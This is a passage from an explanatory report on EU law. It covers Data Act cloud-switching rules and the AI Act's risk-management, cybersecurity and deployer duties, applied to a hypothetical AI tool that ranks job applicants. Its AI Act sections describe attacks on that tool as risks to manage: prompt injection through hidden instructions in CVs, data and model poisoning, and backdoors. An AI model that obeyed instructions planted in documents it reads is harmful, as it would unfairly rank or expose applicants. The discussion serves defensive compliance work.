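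The legal right to leave also doesn't make leaving easy. In TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, the French cloud provider OVHcloud says that "removing the fees still doesn't make leaving simple", because customers are still tied by data in proprietary formats, applications built around one provider's services, and staff trained on one system. OVHcloud competes with the large American providers and would gain if their customers could leave more easily, but its point is sound. An assistant that relies on the source provider's own search program and login system is harder to move than a standard file of open weights.

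The Act deals with this only in part. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help customers reach "functional equivalence", meaning that features offered by both services give materially comparable results for the same input. Other providers must offer open interfaces and, where no common European specification exists, export the data in a commonly used, machine-readable format, but they do not have to rebuild the assistant elsewhere.

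### Article 11 and data from the pump makers

Some of the documents in the index contain sensor readings from customers' pumps. Under another part of the Act, the owner of a connected pump can have its maker share such readings with a repair company. Article 11 lets the maker protect the readings with technical measures such as encryption, as long as the measures do not prevent the owner from using or sharing the readings. The repair company may not remove this protection without the maker's agreement.

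A careless move to another cloud could lead to a breach of Article 11, although that article is not about changing providers. If the repair company stopped applying the confidentiality measures it had agreed with the maker, or unlawfully disclosed the readings, it could have to erase them and every copy, inform the pump's owner and pay compensation. During the overlap, it would have to erase the readings from both clouds.

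The company must also stop offering services based on knowledge gained from the data if there is a serious risk of significant harm, or if stopping them would not be disproportionate. These services might include an assistant fine-tuned on the readings. The company can't remove a few readings from 8 billion weights, so it might have to retrain the model without them. It would be wise to record which training examples came from which pump maker.

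### Foreign governments

Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent governments outside the EU from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU, if handing the data over would conflict with EU or member state law. A foreign court order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and give reasons, and allows a court to review the provider's objections and take account of the legal interests involved.

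Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum the request allows. It must tell the customer before complying, unless the request serves law enforcement and the investigation requires secrecy.

Article 24 does not limit this duty, so it binds both the source and the destination provider. The duty covers the manuals and probably the weights, if they contain no personal data, while the GDPR governs the engineers' names. The duty protects only data held in the EU, so the repair company could lose that protection by choosing a data centre elsewhere. Providers must publish on their websites which country's jurisdiction applies to each service's infrastructure and how they guard against such orders, so the company can compare them before it moves.

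A law cannot stop a foreign government from demanding data, and a provider with offices in two jurisdictions may face contradictory orders. The recitals therefore recommend encryption. Encryption works well for stored documents if the customer holds the key, but a running model would also need confidential computing.

### Charges, enforcement and pending changes

Until 12 January 2027, source providers may charge for a switch, but no more than the costs directly linked to it. From that date, they may not charge for the switch, including the data transfer. The European Commission, in *Data Act explained*, promises that switching will be "free, fast and fluid", but customers still pay normal fees until the contract ends, any penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and the price of any extra help they order. Providers may also continue to pass on the cost of transferring data between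 two services that a customer uses in parallel.

National authorities enforce the switching rules, and each country sets its own penalties. The Act lets data protection authorities impose fines on the GDPR's scale for breaches of some other chapters, but not the chapter on switching. A customer can complain to the national authority or take a dispute to a certified settlement body. That body has 90 days to decide, about as long as the notice and transition periods together. Its decision is binding only if both parties agreed to that beforehand. TechRadar's article describes the coming ban on charges but mentions no fine or ruling under the rules already in force. The Commission must evaluate the switching rules by 12 September 2028.

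The rules may change before then. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the Data Act and several other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced on 21 October 2026 that it had agreed its negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to SCL, a society for technology law, talks can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position.

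Parliament had not adopted a position by then. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report that would add provisions on oversight of the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, wrote that the Council's position would weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training, and expected it to cause debate. The EU's heads of government had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The Council agreed its position about ten weeks before that date.

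For cloud customers, the most important proposals concern old contracts. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes two exemptions in an earlier Council text, both for contracts concluded by 12 September 2025. One covers services the provider has largely adapted to a particular customer. The other covers services from small, medium-sized and slightly larger providers. Neither applies to basic infrastructure, and the limits on switching charges would still apply to all exempted services.

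These exemptions are meant to spare providers from renegotiating contracts, but they would also affect security, because the same set of rules includes the duties to protect data during a switch and to erase it afterwards. If the repair company had signed with a small platform provider in early 2025, it could lose its rights under the Act to both protections until the contract expired, unless the contract already provided for them. It would keep those rights if it rented plain machines instead.

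In a consultation that closed in February 2026, Finland asked the Council to consider a Danish proposal to go further and simplify the whole switching chapter, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). The June draft would also give makers of connected products a new ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets, if they can show a high risk that the secrets would reach entities in countries with weak legal protection. A pump maker might then object to the repair company's choice of cloud provider. The 2023 rules apply unchanged until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

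## The EU AI Act, Article 9 and the deployer duties, applied to a high-risk system

The AI Act divides responsibility for the tool that ranks job applicants between its developer and the employer using it. The developer must manage the tool's risks under Article 9 and protect it from attacks under Article 15. The employer has a shorter list of duties under Article 26.

Article 26 of the Act was Article 29 in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*. The proposal used the term "user" for the employer, which the Act calls a "deployer". Article 29 of the Act now covers how organisations that assess products apply for official approval.

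Under the proposal, a user who suspected a risk had to tell only the provider or distributor, and had to keep logs for an "appropriate" period with no minimum. The law requires the employer to also inform the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, and to keep logs for at least six months.

### High-risk status and the new dates

Annex III of the Act lists employment among the areas in which a stand-alone AI system can be high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft Commission guidelines under which leaving the final decision to a recruiter does not exempt a tool from the high-risk label, because it doesn't change what the tool is for. Dividing the tool into several programs doesn't exempt it either, if their combined output materially influences the decision about a candidate. Considering the programs together also makes sense for security, since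 two tools that are safe separately can leak data together.

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them, because standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
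| Stand-alone, such as the hiring tool | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 9, 15 or 26, but it changed several related rules. The Commission can now limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal protection, but it can't do this for the hiring tool. The regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26.

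If the developer sells the first copy of a tool before 2 December 2027, neither the developer nor a private employer using it has to follow these rules until the tool's design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same version. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

This gives the developer a reason to put off a major redesign, including one that would make the tool safer. The exemption may not last long, because replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change.

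### Article 9 step by step

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a page of its online edition of the Act, risk management continues for as long as the system exists. For the hiring tool, the steps are:

1. **Identify.** The developer lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended.
2. **Estimate.** It works out how likely and how serious each risk is, including under misuse that it could reasonably foresee.
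3. **Evaluate.** It decides which risks need action, and considers any others that come to light after the tool goes on sale.
4. **Treat.** It removes or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, adds controls for those it can't eliminate, and gives employers information and, where appropriate, training.
5. **Test.** It tests the tool before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
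6. **Repeat.** It reviews and updates all of this regularly.

The developer's record could contain these two rows:

| Risk | Identify | Estimate and evaluate | Treat | Test | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | The tool favours one training company's graduates, and others lose interviews | Rare, but could affect every employer, so needs action | Record where all data came from and recheck a sample of the marked CVs | Swap the company names in otherwise identical CVs | New training data or a breach at the contractor |
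| Prompt injection | An instruction in a CV moves its author up the list or exposes other CVs | Uncommon, but easy to attempt, so needs action | Keep the model that reads CVs away from email and the applicant database | Plant instructions in test CVs and revise those that fail | A new model or a newly connected tool |

The name-swapping test can reveal a general preference for one company, but not a backdoor with an unknown trigger. That is one reason to check the data as well as the finished model.

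The estimates can start from the hireEZ collection of CVs, in which fewer than one in 1,000 contained an explicit hidden instruction. If employers process 100,000 CVs a year with the tool, they can expect fewer than 100 such CVs. If one in ten of those gets its author onto a shortlist, fewer than ten honest candidates a year lose a place. A poisoned model is less likely, but it could distort all 100,000 scores.

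For the testing step, the developer might set the maximum success rate for injection attempts at 1%. If 300 independent attempts all fail, that is reasonable evidence that the tool meets this limit, but only against attackers who don't learn from their failures.

Design changes also take priority over warnings. If the developer can feasibly stop the model from emailing files while it reads a CV, warning employers about suspicious CVs is not enough.

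A measure meant to reduce one risk can also cause harm, and Article 9 requires the developer to consider how its measures interact. Suppose the developer adds a filter to detect hidden instructions in CVs. Because such instructions are rare, most of the flagged CVs would probably contain none, as with the web-page detector that Chen and colleagues tested. If the tool automatically rejected every flagged CV, the filter could harm more applicants than the attack would.

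Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Poisoning belongs in the record because the developer can test the model, choose a different one and limit what a poisoned model can do, even though it can't clean the web pages that the model builder copied.

Prompt injection probably belongs under the first step and not under "misuse", because the employer is using the tool as intended when an applicant hides an instruction in a CV. This could matter because the Act's treatment step, read literally, refers only to risks from the first step, although a later paragraph also covers the other risks.

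### Security faults count through their effects

Article 9 covers a security fault only if it could affect someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers a flaw in the upload page that exposes applicants' CVs, because that threatens their right to data protection, but not one that exposes only the developer's price list, because that is a business problem.

Theft of model weights mainly hurts the company that owns them, but it matters under Article 9 if the weights contain memorised CVs or if the thief can use the copy to practise manipulating rankings. Using a stolen key to run up a computing bill normally affects nobody's rights.

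A general severity score therefore can't replace the analysis. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 reflects how easily an attacker can get at data and how badly the system is affected, but not whose data they are or what happens to those people.

### The attacks named in Article 15(5)

Article 15 deals with security directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

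| Named in Article 15(5) | Example in the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An employee of the contractor changes the marks on CVs |
| Model poisoning | The weights that the developer downloads contain a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | A CV's wording makes the model misjudge the candidate |
| Confidentiality attacks | A manager finds out that an employee's CV was in the training data |
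| Model flaws | Another weakness in the model, as the Act does not define the term |

Prompt injection is not on the list, but it fits reasonably well under adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". The general duty should cover it anyway, because an applicant is authorised to submit a CV but not to change how the tool ranks people.

The general duty covers data theft less clearly, because it concerns attempts to alter the system, and a thief who copies CVs from a storage folder alters nothing. Lawyers could disagree over whether this is a "confidentiality attack" on the AI system or an ordinary data breach, but the GDPR applies in either case.

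Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. If the tool learns from employers' interview decisions, a candidate who cheats their way to an interview becomes an example of a good applicant, and the tool may favour similar CVs. If such feedback loops could produce biased results, the developer must reduce that risk as far as possible.

### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* contains six duties that bear on security:

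| Duty | What it means for the employer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Take technical and organisational measures to use the tool as the developer instructs | Only as good as the instructions |
| Input data | Ensure that data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Does not mention malicious text |
| Monitoring | Watch how the tool works, following the instructions | No set frequency |
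| Suspension | Stop using the tool if use under the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Does not cover purely commercial risks |
| Reporting | Report such a risk without undue delay, and a serious incident immediately | The employer has to notice it first |
| Logs | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Only logs under its control, and other laws may set a different period |

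The first duty lets the developer make its own security measures binding on the employer. If the instructions forbid connecting the tool to the company's email, an employer that connects it anyway breaks the law as well as the contract. If this changes the tool substantially, the employer may also legally become its provider, with all the developer's duties. The original developer must then help the employer, for example by disclosing known failures.

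A developer could try to shift too much responsibility to employers by filling the instructions with long lists of things they must never do. The main protection against this is the order of risk measures in Article 9, which puts instructions after design changes and controls.

The duty on input data does little against prompt injection. The employer decides which CVs to upload, but applicants write them, and a CV that is relevant to the vacancy can still contain a hidden instruction.

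Human oversight is more useful. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who reads only the ten highest-ranked CVs will miss an honest candidate ranked eleventh, so it would be sensible to check some lower-ranked CVs too.

The employer needs only reason to believe that the tool may present a risk, not proof of an attack, to suspend it. The 2021 proposal also required users to interrupt use after a serious incident, but the final article requires only a report. This should make little difference in most cases, since a serious incident is itself a good reason to suspect a continuing risk.

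Six months of logs may not be enough for slow investigations. An employer that learns in December that somebody manipulated a ranking in May may already have deleted the evidence. But longer storage also gives thieves more to steal, as Cursor's year-old session records showed. Employers could keep the technical records longer and delete the text of the CVs sooner, if other laws allow it.

### Who must act when a supplier is breached

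Suppose criminals break into the contractor that marks CVs for the developer. What each company has to do depends on whether the criminals only copied the CVs or also changed the marks:

| | They copied CVs | They changed the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Tells the developer | Also helps to identify the changed records |
| Developer | Deals with the data breach under the GDPR and reviews its risk assessment | Checks the model, then corrects, disables or withdraws the tool if necessary |
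| Employer | Finds out whether its applicants are affected and whether it has GDPR duties of its own | Suspends the tool if it has reason to suspect a risk, and informs the developer and the authority |

Merely copying data from the contractor's storage may not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act. The term covers incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead to certain kinds of harm, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and the copying is not clearly an incident of the hiring tool. If the changed marks caused the tool to discriminate against a group of applicants, the developer would have to report it to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it.

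The contractor has few direct duties under the Act, so its contract with the developer matters. Article 25(4), which the European Parliament and Council rewrote in 2026, requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply. The 2026 regulation also subjects breaches to the Act's middle tier of fines, which for large companies go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

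The article sets no deadline for warning the developer about a break-in. In the Fireworks case, Notion first heard of its loss in November, weeks after the October break-ins. A developer should therefore specify a deadline in hours or days. The employer has no contract with the contractor, so it depends on the developer to pass the warning on.

Free and open-source tools are exempt from the agreement requirement, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The volunteers behind a free library therefore owe the developer no such help. If attackers compromise a library like LiteLLM and use it to steal the developer's credentials, the developer has to detect the theft and respond on its own.

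### A list of risks derived from the law

Article 9 requires developers to identify risks but doesn't list them. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (September 2026), Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues tried to extract such a list from Articles 9 to 15.

They first divided Articles 8 to 15 into 111 separate statements, using the articles' structure and words such as "shall" and "may". They then removed 24 that imposed no duty on companies, such as permissions and instructions to the Commission. Four AI specialists sorted the remaining 87 requirements into three groups, giving more weight to judgements they were confident about:

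| Kind of requirement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses a risk specific to AI | 27 | 31% |
| Requires a process | 40 | 46% |
| Requires a document | 20 | 23% |

None of Article 9's 18 requirements fell into the first group. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that, by design, the law leaves developers to work out the risks, and that the risks mentioned in the other articles are only a minimum.

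The specialists also wrote a short label for each risk they saw in a requirement. Two researchers merged 107 such labels into 40 sources of risk. Seventeen concern data, thirteen concern how people use AI, and ten are technical. Five of the ten technical sources come from the single sentence in Article 15(5) that names poisoning and the other attacks.

The list is a useful starting point, but it omits much of what has gone wrong in practice. It has no separate entry for prompt injection, stolen supplier credentials or unsafe combinations of tools. The researchers note that it also omits unexpected model behaviour and changes in the data a system encounters. They did not examine Article 26, so the list leaves out the employer's duties as well.

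The sorting also involved judgement. Agreement was weakest for the group of AI-specific risks, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. All four specialists worked for the same institution and had technical backgrounds, and lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently. The study also uses the law as first published. Three of its entries refer to Article 10(5), which the 2026 regulation deleted, moving most of its content to a new Article 4a.

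### The draft European standards

Two standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are meant to turn Articles 9 and 15 into more detailed instructions. Both are still drafts, as the "pr" in their names indicates. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

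**prEN 18282** covers cybersecurity. The published opening of the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, shows a process that examines the system's circumstances first, followed by its vulnerabilities, threats and risks. The draft then sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the attacks in Article 15(5). It also has chapters on testing, including red-team tests, and on documentation.

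The draft gives only about a page to threats specific to generative AI, although the rest of it also applies to language models. That may be too little for the hiring tool, since prompt injection is the attack any applicant can attempt.

The draft also covers only weaknesses specific to AI. Ordinary security is still necessary, since a developer could follow the standard closely and still lose its data through a stolen password. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the developer may use another measure but must justify the choice in writing.

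**prEN 18228** covers risk management. According to *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, it requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. It is not meant for risks to the organisation itself, which fits Article 9's focus on harm to people.

| | prEN 18282 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cybersecurity | Risk management |
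| Start of European consultation | 7 May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Latest known step | Consultation stage closed on 6 July 2026 | German consultation ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Planned publication | 12 January 2027 | No date found in the catalogues |

The closing date for prEN 18282 comes from ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. No result of that consultation seems to be public. Even if the standard is published on schedule, developers will have less than eleven months before the rules apply to stand-alone systems, and the EU still has to list the standard in the Official Journal. The legal dates would not move if the standards were late.

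To speed up work that is already late, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard could skip its final vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, so a known gap could remain in the first. The organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary. The quality management standard, EN 18286, did have a final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

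Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Price is another obstacle, since the German institute charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft.

### Vague terms and acceptable risk

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", but neither article sets a numerical threshold. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the Act's security provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine learning research.

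A defender of the Act can reply that fixed numbers would soon be out of date because attackers improve, and that a success rate means little without details of the test. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that EU product laws normally state general goals and leave the technical detail to standards.

That reply is convincing for the choice of security measures but weaker for acceptable risk. The law leaves the level of acceptable risk to the standards, but the draft standard lets the developer decide, and the applicants who lose interviews have no part in the decision. One developer could accept injections succeeding in 1% of attempts and another in 5%, and both could claim to comply.

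No independent assessor has to check the developer's judgement before sale. Among the stand-alone systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessment. A market surveillance authority can challenge the developer later, but by then employers may have used the tool on thousands of people.

*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers a partial answer. It proposes tests for whether mitigation is appropriate and suggests adjusting security and other controls to the seriousness of the risk. Such tests would help authorities compare developers' reasons, even without a single numerical limit.

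The Act already requires developers to state in the instructions the level of cybersecurity they tested. If they also had to publish the threshold they chose, the number of attempts and how far the attacker could adapt, employers could compare tools, and applicants' representatives could object to a threshold they found too loose.

### The most capable models and the Cyber Resilience Act

The model inside the tool may also fall under Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets security rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The builder of such a model must test it against attacks and adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

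This duty mainly helps prevent the theft of weights and the misuse of a dangerous model. It does not protect the developer's hiring tool from a manipulated CV, and it does not apply if the tool uses a less capable model.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU regulation on the security of hardware and software products. It requires manufacturers, for example, to fix vulnerabilities, provide security updates and keep a list of the components in their software. It therefore covers much of the ordinary security that prEN 18282 leaves out.

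If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the law treats it as also meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The 2026 regulation repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing the relationship between the two laws. The developer still has to consider poisoning and similar attacks because, under a recital of the AI Act, the risk assessment should include them.

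The shortcut may not be available for the hiring tool if employers use it only through a website, because the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover such services. It covers software that customers install, along with any remote processing the software needs. A developer that sells both an installed version and a web version could therefore have to follow different security laws for the same model.

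Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone systems. Its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, whereas the AI Act normally allows 15 days to report a serious incident.
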